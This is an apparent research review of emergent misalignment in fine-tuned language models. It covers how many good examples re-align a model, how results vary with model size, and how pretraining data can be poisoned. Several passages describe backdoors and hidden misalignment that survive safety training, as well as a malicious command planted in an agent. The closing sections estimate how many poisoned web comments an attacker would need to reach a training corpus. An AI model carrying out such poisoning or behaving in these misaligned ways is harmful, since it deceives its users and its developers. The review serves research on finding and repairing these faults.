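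Each level has its own threshold number of examples. Ordinary helpful conversations show the model behaving well on prompts like those in the standard test, so they should restore the first level quickly. But few of their prompts resemble the harmful data, so they may do little to correct misbehaviour tied to such prompts, much as clean text does little to remove a backdoor if it never contains the trigger.

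### Good answers on the standard questions

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the best-known result. Researchers at OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only one of its answers (0.1%) counted as misaligned, and that one was ambiguous. Thirty-five steps of four examples make 140, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Even at 200, the repair took only a thirtieth as many examples as the original fine-tuning.

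Training on correct health advice worked almost as well as training on secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that data from the same domain reverses the original fine-tuning more effectively, while data from another domain mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

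On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The number of examples needed to return a model to its original level therefore depends on how many kinds of question the standard test includes. The researchers warn that their results apply only to this type of emergent misalignment and don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behaviour.

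### When the good answers are longer than the bad ones

In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 32. Misalignment fell sharply within the first five steps of safe training, or about 40 examples. The second round of risky advice did not misalign the model again, so the model seemed to have recovered at the third level as well as the first.

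The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. The apparent resistance had come from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety.

The effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results section still describes re-alignment and emphasizes that the model was no longer resistant. Either way, 40 examples is not a reliable estimate of how many a 14-billion-parameter model needs.

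Answer length could distort the count in at least two ways. A longer answer contains more tokens, so 40 long answers may have considerably more effect than 40 short ones. The model may also learn to write long answers, which may tend to include more warnings and qualifications. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

The researchers also ran the phases in the opposite order, starting with safe advice. This initial training did not protect the model. Its misalignment rate fluctuated more during the risky phase but still reached relatively high levels.

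### Which good examples repair a model

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared three kinds of repair data, using the same number of examples of each. Epifano first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 of ordinary chat, then trained it on 1,712 repair examples in 107 steps. The quality scores below are for answers to medical questions not used in training, on a scale from 0 to 100.

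| Repair data | Misaligned answers | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |

The rates are averages over three training runs. Correct medical answers worked far better than general chat, and they worked almost equally well whether the questions came from the harmful data or were new. A developer who knows which subject the bad data covered can therefore repair much of the damage without finding the bad examples. No treatment brought medical quality back to the original model's 85.5.

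The corrections should mostly avoid the length problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, because Epifano told the model that wrote them to stay within 25% of the length of the bad answers. The chat answers were also similar in length to the corrections. Epifano tried only one number of repair examples, so 1,712 is an upper limit on the number of corrections needed to get below 3%, and the actual number could be much lower.

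The timing of the good examples also mattered. In a separate experiment, Epifano corrected half of the bad medical answers, 3,425 of them, before training the model on the data. That model still gave misaligned answers 14.1% of the time. The model in the table had trained on twice as many bad answers and half as many corrections, yet ended at 2.4% because the corrections came last. The number of good examples needed for a repair therefore can't be inferred from experiments that mix good and bad data, such as those that measured how much of a dataset must be wrong before GPT-4o becomes misaligned.

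The same advantage could work against the developer if the model is trained on more bad data after the repair. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, or whether the model would still misbehave on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

### Good answers in contexts like the harmful training

*Conditional misalignment* does test such prompts. The researchers misaligned GPT-4o with insecure code, then trained separate copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked each copy the eight standard questions, both with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string.

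Misalignment fell as the number of good examples rose, both with and without the coding prompt. On the standard questions, it was close to zero after 10,000 examples. With the coding prompt, some misalignment remained at all three example counts. After 10,000 examples, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

The 0.41% rate corresponds to about ten answers out of 2,400, since the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and trained three copies of the model for each number of examples. They report that this was ten times the rate without the coding prompt, which would be about one answer in 2,400. After 10,000 examples, a developer who tolerates misbehaviour in 1% of answers would consider the model repaired at the second level, but one who tolerates only 0.1% would not consider it repaired.

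Such a low rate is also easy to miss. A tester who sampled 100 answers under the coding prompt, spread evenly over the questions, would have about a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.9959 to the power 100). The tester would also have to think to try a coding prompt, which is unlikely without knowing that the model had once trained on bad code.

The result doesn't seem to be specific to one model or dataset. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions after 10,000 examples but still gave some under the coding prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, traces of misalignment remained after about 43,000 examples. Replacing the conversations with Alpaca, another set of instructions and answers, produced the same pattern.

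The gap between the first two levels was far wider when the good conversations were mixed in with the insecure code. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0% for that mix and still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. So a small amount of good data was enough to make the model look aligned on the standard questions, but even a large amount did little to change its behavior in contexts like the harmful training. Here too, good examples seem to have worked much better when used after the bad data than when mixed with it.

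All the repair data in these experiments was general conversation or instructions. Secure code might clear the remaining misalignment with far fewer examples, since it shows the model behaving well on the kind of prompt that still produces misaligned answers. The OpenAI finding that secure code also did more to reduce insecure code is consistent with this. If so, the second level requires many examples mainly when the developer doesn't know what the harmful data looked like.

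### Whether larger models return more readily

The theory of elasticity, from Ji and colleagues, offers a reason why re-alignment might be cheap and get cheaper with size. It treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, with good prediction of a dataset amounting to good compression of it. When further training disturbs the model, the theory predicts

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset the model has learned from, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, so the smallest ones lose the most. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

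According to this theory, a little fine-tuning can undo safety training because safety training uses far less data than pretraining. The theory could also apply to a misaligned model, where the harmful dataset is the smallest and its effect should be the easiest to undo. Suppose a model learned to be a good assistant from a million examples and became misaligned through 6,000. Further training that shifted its fit to the assistant data by one unit would shift its fit to the harmful data by about 167 units (1,000,000 ÷ 6,000), so the misalignment should fade long before the good behaviour did.

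The theory applies to re-alignment only when the new data is much smaller than the existing dataset. With 6,000 harmful examples, 140 repair examples meet that condition but 10,000 do not. The theory also treats all the training data as a single pool, so the order of the data should make no difference, but in Epifano's experiments it made a large difference.

The claim about size comes from experiments, not from the formula. Larger models lost safe behaviour faster at first, which suggests that misaligning a model takes fewer examples the larger it is. This supports the same conclusion about re-alignment only by analogy, because a model that reverts towards its pretraining data reverts towards text by malicious people as well as kind ones.

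Ji and colleagues report that the more thoroughly they had aligned a model, the faster it returned to its earlier behaviour when they trained it the opposite way. If re-aligned models behave similarly, training them on more good examples wouldn't make them harder to misalign again, and might make them become misaligned faster at first.

### A re-alignment test at three sizes

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned and then re-aligned models of different sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. In each phase, the models went through the examples three times.

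The harm test uses 320 prompts that invite responses such as insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. Another model rated ten answers to each prompt, and only the most harmful one counted. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful), and the original models averaged 0.07.

| Model | After 800 wrong answers | After 800 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano, average | 0.67 | about 0.56 |

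The last figure follows from the average over all three models, 0.43. GPT-4.1, the largest model, started out the most harmful and recovered almost completely, while the smaller models hardly recovered with the same number of good examples.

Nano trained at a twentieth of the learning rate of the other two models, so comparing it with them isn't a fair test of size. Mini had the same learning rate as the full model. Judging by the averages, mini ended at about 0.38 or higher, unless nano became more harmful during the repair. That would still be twice the full model's score. But uncertainty about the sizes and training of OpenAI's models limits this comparison too.

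The result also depends on how the researchers measured recovery. When they asked the models to choose between harmful and harmless courses of action, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 0.92 to 0.09 after the repair, so the small models must have recovered substantially too. Yet the small models still gave bad answers to the harmful prompts. Many of those prompts call for a refusal or at least a careful answer, and training on correct trivia doesn't teach a model to give either. The larger model may have been better at recovering habits that the repair data didn't show.

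The results for models trained on insecure code are inconclusive. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then 6,000 of secure code, and again found that the full model recovered most. Nano's score went from 0.21 to 0.23, so the secure code had no visible benefit, but at nano's low learning rate the insecure code had little effect either.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only how far each model recovers after a fixed number of examples. Nobody seems to have counted the good examples needed to repair deliberately misaligned models at several sizes. Separate studies report 40 examples for Qwen2.5-14B and 140 for GPT-4o, but these figures don't show whether larger models need more, because the two experiments differed in their harmful data, their repair data and the length of the answers.

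### Three possibilities

Larger models could take fewer examples both to misalign and to re-align, fewer only to misalign, or no fewer for either. As a made-up example, suppose that a small model takes 1,000 bad examples to misalign and 200 good ones to re-align, and that wherever a large model needs fewer examples, it needs a tenth as many.

| Model | Bad examples to misalign | Good examples to repair | Good examples per bad one |
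|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Large, if both get cheaper | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Large, if only misaligning gets cheaper | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Large, if neither gets cheaper | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

If larger models take fewer examples both to misalign and to re-align, they are easier to damage, but a developer who notices can fix the damage with very little data. If they take fewer examples only to misalign, the repair needs as much data as it does for a small model, while 100 bad examples can get into the training data unnoticed more easily than 1,000. Researchers can't tell from the ratio in the last column whether both numbers fell or neither did, so they need the number of examples for misaligning and for re-aligning.

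At the first level of recovery, the evidence leans towards the view that larger models need fewer examples to re-align, not just to misalign. The GPT-4.1 result and Canale's results both suggest that repair works better in larger models, although Canale was correcting faults the models already had.

It is harder to tell whether larger models need fewer examples for both misaligning and re-aligning or for neither, because the evidence on misaligning depends on the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the results for reckless medical advice fit a number of examples that stays constant as models grow, while the results for insecure code make a falling number more likely.

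Researchers counting good examples would also have to account for how misaligned each model is at the start. If 800 bad examples misalign a large model more than a small one, the large model could need more good examples even if it learns more from each. Researchers could avoid this problem by first misaligning every model to the same rate, or by counting the examples needed to halve the rate, as Canale did.

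At the second level, size could have the opposite effect. The models that remained misaligned under coding prompts were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and there is no small model to compare them with. But misbehaviour tied to coding prompts resembles a backdoor, and in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived safety training better in larger models. A larger model might therefore need fewer good examples to pass the standard test but more to behave well in the contexts where it first learned to misbehave. If so, a developer who stopped training as soon as the model passed the test would leave more hidden misalignment in a larger model.

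## What can distort a comparison between model sizes

The learning rate, the test questions and the way researchers handle incoherent answers can each change whether a large model looks easier to misalign than a small one. These choices distort the comparison mainly when they affect small and large models differently.

### Learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but its misalignment, measured as the gap between the insecure and secure versions, fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. Using that result in their comparison of 13 models would have moved GPT-4o from second most misaligned to sixth.

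The slower training may also have taught the narrow task less thoroughly. Task performance was close to its maximum, so even large differences in learning would barely affect it. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly followed how well a model had learned the training data, whatever the learning-rate schedule. Either way, a learning rate that is too low makes a model look resistant. Schreiber and Goldstein set each open model's learning rate by rules of thumb, so part of their size trend could come from those rules.

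It isn't clear how the learning rate should change with size. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives that the rate for full fine-tuning should fall in inverse proportion to the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). The same rule holds for one way of setting up LoRA. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine Qwen3 and Llama models on ordinary business tasks and found that the best LoRA rate stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about 33 times lower, and they couldn't tell from their data whether it fell with size.

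An invented example shows how training two models at the same learning rate could mislead in full fine-tuning. Suppose a small model learns best at a rate of 0.00004 and a large one, four times as wide, at 0.00001. They are equally susceptible, and each gives misaligned answers 20% of the time after 5,000 harmful examples at its own best rate. If both are trained at 0.00001, the large model still gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, but the small model does so only 5% of the time because the rate is a quarter of its best. If both are trained at 0.00004, the small model's figure is 20%, but training damages the large model so badly that only 8% of its answers are both coherent and misaligned.

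| Learning rate | Small model | Large model | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 for both | 5% | 20% | Large model four times as susceptible |
| 0.00004 for both | 20% | 8% | Large model less than half as susceptible |
| Each model's best | 20% | 20% | None |

Larger models seem to fail first as the learning rate rises. At a LoRA learning rate of 0.003, Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama that O'Neill and colleagues tested, did not improve on its starting point in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and batch size.

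Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for all eight models in EMERGE, their benchmark of thirteen datasets and eight kinds of bad behaviour. Two of the datasets directly teach a behaviour that EMERGE measures, either hallucination or sycophancy, so they can be used to check whether each model learned what it was taught. On a scale where 1 means always misbehaving, six of the models shifted by 0.48 to 0.995 on hallucination and by 0.22 to 0.83 on sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.01 and 0.05, and Qwen3.8-27B didn't shift at all.

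Those two models looked the most resistant to emergent misalignment. If they hardly learned the narrow behaviour, their low scores are poor evidence of how far they would generalize it. The check is coarse, with 23 questions on hallucination and 71 on sycophancy, all about subjects missing from the training data. Leaving both models out changes the rank correlation between size and average shift from about −0.1 to about 0.26, which is still far too weak to establish a trend with six models.

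The learning rate alone doesn't show how strongly a researcher trained a model. EMERGE's rate is a hundredth of the best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' tests, but LoRA also multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor. That factor was 11.3 (64/√32) in EMERGE and 0.5 (32/64) in O'Neill and colleagues' tests. Multiplying each rate by its factor gives 0.00011 for EMERGE and 0.0005 for the other tests, so EMERGE's updates were only about four times smaller.

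### Steps, epochs and adapters

With a fixed number of examples, smaller batches mean more gradient steps, and O'Neill and colleagues found that they also lead to a lower loss. A researcher who used smaller batches for large models, perhaps to fit them into memory, would train those models more thoroughly and could wrongly conclude that large models are more susceptible. Changing the learning rate might compensate, but the evidence conflicts on how much to change it. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that the best LoRA learning rate rises in proportion to batch size, while O'Neill and colleagues found that it hardly changes.

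When models are trained for different numbers of epochs, the one trained for fewer usually looks less susceptible. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes preventing emergent misalignment by penalizing certain internal features during fine-tuning. The method worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned as training continued. A large model tested after three epochs could therefore look more susceptible than a small one tested after one. Extra epochs don't always have this effect, since Betley and colleagues saw no increase in misalignment from them.

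Using the same LoRA rank at every size gives models different capacities to change. For a square weight matrix of width d, a LoRA of rank r has 2r/d times as many weights as the matrix. At rank 32, that is 3.1% for a width of 2,048 and 0.8% for a width of 8,192, although the wider matrix's LoRA has four times as many weights. A shared rank therefore makes large models look more resistant if the percentage limits learning, and more susceptible if the number of trainable weights does.

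Adapter rank is probably a minor problem in most of these studies. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, O'Neill and colleagues found almost no difference in loss between ranks 32 and 64, and no gain above 64. Rank matters more for small adapters. In Lelle's experiments, one small adapter lost nearly half its attack success when Lelle halved its rank.

Mixing full fine-tuning with LoRA distorts the comparison only slightly if the researcher tunes the learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. If a study fully fine-tuned its small models and used LoRA for its large ones, the large ones would look slightly more resistant to change. They would look much more resistant if the study also trained LoRA at the lower learning rate that suits full fine-tuning.

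### Models that differ in more than size

Post-training can change susceptibility as much as size does. Schreiber and Goldstein tested DeepSeek-V3.1 before and after its training as an assistant. The gap between the insecure and secure versions averaged 3.7 points for the assistant and 1.8 for the base model, though both have 671 billion parameters. In Qwen3-30B, the base model had the larger gap, at 0.7 points compared with 0.3 for the assistant. If a developer gives its largest models more or better post-training, size could therefore look either harmful or protective.

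Distillation can distort comparisons within a model family. A small model trained on a larger one's predictions may have picked up some of the larger model's weaknesses, which would narrow the gap between them. In Gemma 2, distillation may even have reversed the trend with size. Comparing models across families avoids this problem but introduces the much larger differences between families.

For mixture-of-experts models, the comparison also depends on how researchers count parameters. O'Neill and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters reached about the same loss after fine-tuning as a dense model with 8.5 billion parameters. The dense model's size is close to the geometric mean of the Qwen3 model's total and active parameter counts, √(30.5 × 3.3), or about 10 billion. Two larger mixture-of-experts models fitted the same rule.

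By this rule, DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as a model of about 158 billion parameters (√(671 × 37)) and Qwen3-235B as one of about 72 billion, roughly the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llamas. None of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models would then exceed 200 billion parameters, their threshold for emergent misalignment from insecure code. The trend would still hold across their 12 open models, since the correlation with the logarithm of size is about 0.75 for the geometric mean, almost the same as for total parameters. However, the rule comes from prediction error on ordinary tasks and may not apply to traits.

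When a model's size is undisclosed, the estimate used in its place can strengthen or weaken a trend. Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, which places its strong misalignment among the large models and supports their trend. If the estimate had been 20 billion, the same result would have counted against the trend.

Newer models are often more capable than older ones of the same size. If the large models in a comparison are also the newest, a trend in the number of examples needed could come from capability or recent training methods rather than size. Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of size by testing models of the same size from different generations.

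### Which answers count as misaligned

Studies of emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers, which can hide misalignment in small models. Suppose two models each give 300 misaligned answers out of 1,000. If the small model's incoherent answers include 200 misaligned ones and 100 others, discarding them leaves 100 misaligned answers out of 700, or 14%. If the large model's include only 20 misaligned ones and 10 others, discarding them leaves 280 out of 970, or 29%. The filter makes the large model look twice as misaligned as the small one. Something similar could have happened in EMERGE, where fine-tuning reduced coherence twice as much in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen3-32B.

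Mistaking incompetence for malice makes small models look more misaligned than they are, because they make more mistakes. A forum critique of these evaluations describes a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations. When a user asked whether it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, the model answered yes. The judge marked the answer as misaligned, but a lack of knowledge about electricity is a more likely explanation.

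The same critics argue that emergent misalignment requires a broad change in a model's persona. In their view, a fine-tuned model that only does what its training data taught doesn't qualify, and neither does one that overfits and carries the data's style or format into unrelated answers, though they accept that the boundaries aren't sharp. Their model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving in a mocking, fictional voice, and another, trained on database queries, answered ordinary users with code. The standard judge counted such answers as misaligned. When the critics described the training data to the judge and asked it to look only for changes of persona, the measured rates fell. Overfitting inflates the result for whichever model size is more prone to it, and nobody seems to have measured which size that is.

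Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model give misaligned answers a few per cent of the time. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on scatological answers. The two copies gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. A 5% rate in a small model trained on harmful data is therefore weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

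A control model trained on good answers to the same prompts solves much of this problem. EMERGE has such controls for twelve of its thirteen datasets. The controls shifted by an average of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the models trained on bad answers. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, the one control dataset with different prompts. Some of that model's apparent susceptibility to insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

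### Questions, judges and limits of the scale

A small set of questions can favour one model over another. Schreiber and Goldstein used Betley and colleagues' eight questions and found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered GPT-4o's alignment score by 32 percentage points on the question asking for its wish, but by only 2 on the one where a user complains about a husband. Swapping a question or two could change the average considerably. In EMERGE, 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

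A referee reviewing the original Nature paper raised the small number of questions as an issue. According to the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues replied that exact quantification was "not that important", since the questions clearly showed that the effect exists. That is a fair defence of their main finding, but a comparison between model sizes depends on exact quantities.

The choice of judge matters mostly when researchers combine results from different studies. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and threshold rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A large model scored by one group and a small one scored by another could therefore show a threefold difference even if they behaved the same. Within a study, the same judge scores every model, so much of the error cancels out. In EMERGE, both judges ranked all eight models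 in the same order, and trying fifteen combinations of thresholds changed the order only among four models with similar scores. Some error can remain if small models' answers are harder to interpret.

Floors and ceilings are harder to deal with, because correcting for them can reverse a ranking. Averaged over EMERGE's datasets, fine-tuning raised the rate of deception by 12 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, which started at 70%, and by 14 in Qwen3-32B, which started at 57%. As a fraction of the distance from the starting rate to 100%, Gemma-4-31B shifted more, by 0.43 compared with 0.33. Raw differences make models that start near the ceiling look harder to shift, while the correction can exaggerate small changes in them, so researchers should report both the raw and corrected figures.

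### Too few runs and too few large models

Training the same model twice can give quite different results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, Llama-3.1-70B's gap was twice as large with one random seed as with the other. EMERGE used single runs, so it can't measure this variation. Its confidence intervals are narrow (0.231 to 0.241 for Qwen3-8B), but they include only the variation that comes from the choice of test questions.

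Such noise can create or hide a trend, especially when a comparison includes few large models. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be responsible for their correlation. When calculated from their results with size on a logarithmic scale, the correlation falls only from about 0.75 to 0.67 without those two models. The trend therefore depends on the four largest models together, not just on those two.

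### An experiment to measure the threshold count

A proper test would use one model family, ideally with the same architecture, pretraining text and post-training at every size, and no distillation. Five sizes from 4 to 400 billion parameters would cover a hundredfold range. No current family is ideal. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 because newer Qwen releases lack its range of small and large dense models, but its largest dense model has only 32 billion parameters. Researchers would have to pretrain larger dense models themselves, or use mixture-of-experts models and report results by both total and active parameters.

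Before using any harmful data, the researchers would tune the learning rate for each model size on a neutral task. They would keep the batch size the same throughout and repeat some runs at half and double the chosen rate. If the order of the thresholds changed, the size effect would depend on the learning rate.

They would then train separate models on 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 12,800 different harmful examples, for one epoch each. Nine doses, five seeds and five model sizes make 225 runs. They would use another 225 runs to teach a harmless trait of similar difficulty, such as using old-fashioned names for birds. If the threshold fell equally fast with size for both traits, faster learning in general would be enough to explain the drop. They would also train control models on good answers to the harmful prompts to measure how much misalignment comes from fine-tuning itself.

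Researchers should test each run on the subject of its training data and on many unrelated subjects. They could then compare models that learned the narrow task equally well, at a moderate rate such as 80%, to see whether larger models carry more of it over to other subjects. They should publish the rates with and without incoherent answers, and have people check a sample of answers from each model size.

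For each size, they would fit a curve such as

E = E₀ + (C − E₀) · nʰ / (nʰ + mʰ)

where E is the rate of misaligned answers after n examples, E₀ the rate before training, C the ceiling, m the number of examples that produces half the possible rise, and h the steepness. For a target rate t between E₀ and C, the threshold count is

n = m · ((t − E₀) / (C − t))^(1/h)

A target of 5% might suit a developer. Repeating the calculation at 1% and 10% would show whether the effect of model size depends on the target. If a model never reached the target, the researchers would report its threshold as above 12,800 examples rather than leave the model out.

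Finally, they would fit the thresholds n to a power law in model size N, n ∝ N^−b. If b is 0.5, the threshold falls tenfold between 4 and 400 billion parameters, which would be easy to detect with doses spaced a factor of two apart. If b is 0.1, it falls only 1.6-fold, and they would need more closely spaced doses near the threshold and probably more than five seeds to detect it.

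## What follows for the robustness of frontier models

An argument that the largest models are becoming easier to corrupt needs several claims to hold at once, and researchers have tested most of them only on much smaller models. For an attacker who plants documents on the web, the argument is:

1. The number of poisoned documents needed stays flat or falls beyond the sizes tested.
2. This holds for consequential behaviour, such as running a malicious command, as well as for simple backdoors.
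3. Larger corpora give attackers and accidents more openings.
4. Screening misses a few hundred documents.
5. Later training does not remove the effect.

Frontier models become more vulnerable as they grow. A backdoor can take only 250 documents to plant, but those documents do no harm if a filter removes them or if fine-tuning erases the backdoor before release.

Bad examples can also reach a model through fine-tuning data that a customer uploads, or through data that the developer made. The size of the web corpus doesn't matter in those cases, and the evidence is different.

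### 250 documents among 15 trillion tokens

Llama 3 8B's roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter come to about 15 trillion tokens. In a corpus of that size, the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents make up

420,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000028%

or one token in 36 million. That share is 58 times smaller than in the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned. No published experiment appears to have tested whether 250 documents would still be enough.

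The best reason to expect this is that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about constant while the corpus grew more than twentyfold, and may even have fallen slightly. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, published charts in which the 600-million-parameter model starts producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest models after about 100 to 125.

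The number needed could instead rise as fast as the results allow, from 100 documents at 12 billion tokens to 250 at 260 billion. If it kept rising along the same power law, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 840 documents, compared with more than 14,000 if the share of the corpus stayed the same as at 260 billion tokens.

But this calculation assumes that nothing new happens at larger scales. With 250 poisoned documents in 15 trillion tokens, a model would train on an average of 60 billion clean tokens between poisoned documents. Assuming batches of 16 million tokens, that is 3,750 clean training steps. Backdoors in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models faded slowly during clean training, so if poisoned documents were far enough apart, the effect of each might disappear before the next one appeared. The number needed could then rise abruptly, and smaller experiments could not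 be used to predict it.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the government-backed 2025 International AI Safety Report takes the 250-document result as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. That reading is fair for corpora of up to 260 billion tokens, but Anthropic is more cautious about larger ones, writing that it remains unclear how far the trend will hold.

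### Behaviour that would matter to an attacker

Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command in an agent through pretraining data alone. The attack's success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their main experiment shows that consequential behaviour can be planted, but it used about half a million poisoned documents, so it leaves open whether a few hundred would be enough.

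*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the count rule extends beyond gibberish. The researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, mixing in short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

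Because the training corpus grew with the model, some pairs of runs contained similar amounts of poisoned text even though its share of the corpus differed tenfold. The token counts below are calculated from the model sizes and these shares, and the shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Model | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
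|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining on the same amount of poison, the 65- and 709-million-parameter models had shifted about equally, even though the poison made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's data. The middle pair of models matches less well, which may indicate some dilution. The preference for one aircraft maker over another has no trigger, so the rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share may not depend on one, at least for beliefs this specific.

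The evidence on harmful actions is less favourable to the argument, because a few hundred poisoned examples were not enough to plant a malicious command in the agents studied by either Pallakonda and colleagues or Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also planted only one fixed command. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make a coding agent write vulnerabilities tailored to each program, which would be harder to spot.

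No one has documented such an attack in full outside a laboratory either. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a case in which a dormant implant in deployed agents was later activated and caused widespread destruction. Matsuoka found examples of the separate steps but no case that combined them.

### Whether poisoned text reaches the corpus

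Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment posted on a web page is to end up in pretraining data. They simulated the comments on archived pages rather than posting any. Of 181,857 pages in a recent crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

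0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

for a page picked at random. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the number of comments posted would be about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Spam protection that doesn't show up in an archived page would block some comments, and the filters came from a single open dataset, Dolma 3. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so about 250 of them would hold roughly 12,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the same number of Souly and colleagues' documents. It isn't known whether so little text could plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also found that poisoning through online adverts fails because crawlers don't extract the adverts' text.

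Some opponents of AI run services that feed web crawlers false or meaningless pages, and some of these pages have already reached real corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 564 distinct documents from three such services in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora, between January and June 2026. It also reports one page in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, from a search of more than 443 million of its documents. The developers of the tools behind these services ran all three themselves, and the paper reports no backdoor in the pages. The finding shows that deliberately bad text can enter training corpora, but it does not show that anyone has changed a model this way.

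A larger corpus gives attackers more openings if the developer crawls more sites, but not if the developer repeats the same text or adds text written by models. Anthropic also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data, since someone who could get one page into a corpus could make that page longer. By that reasoning, needing the same number of examples for larger models helps attackers less than it seems to.

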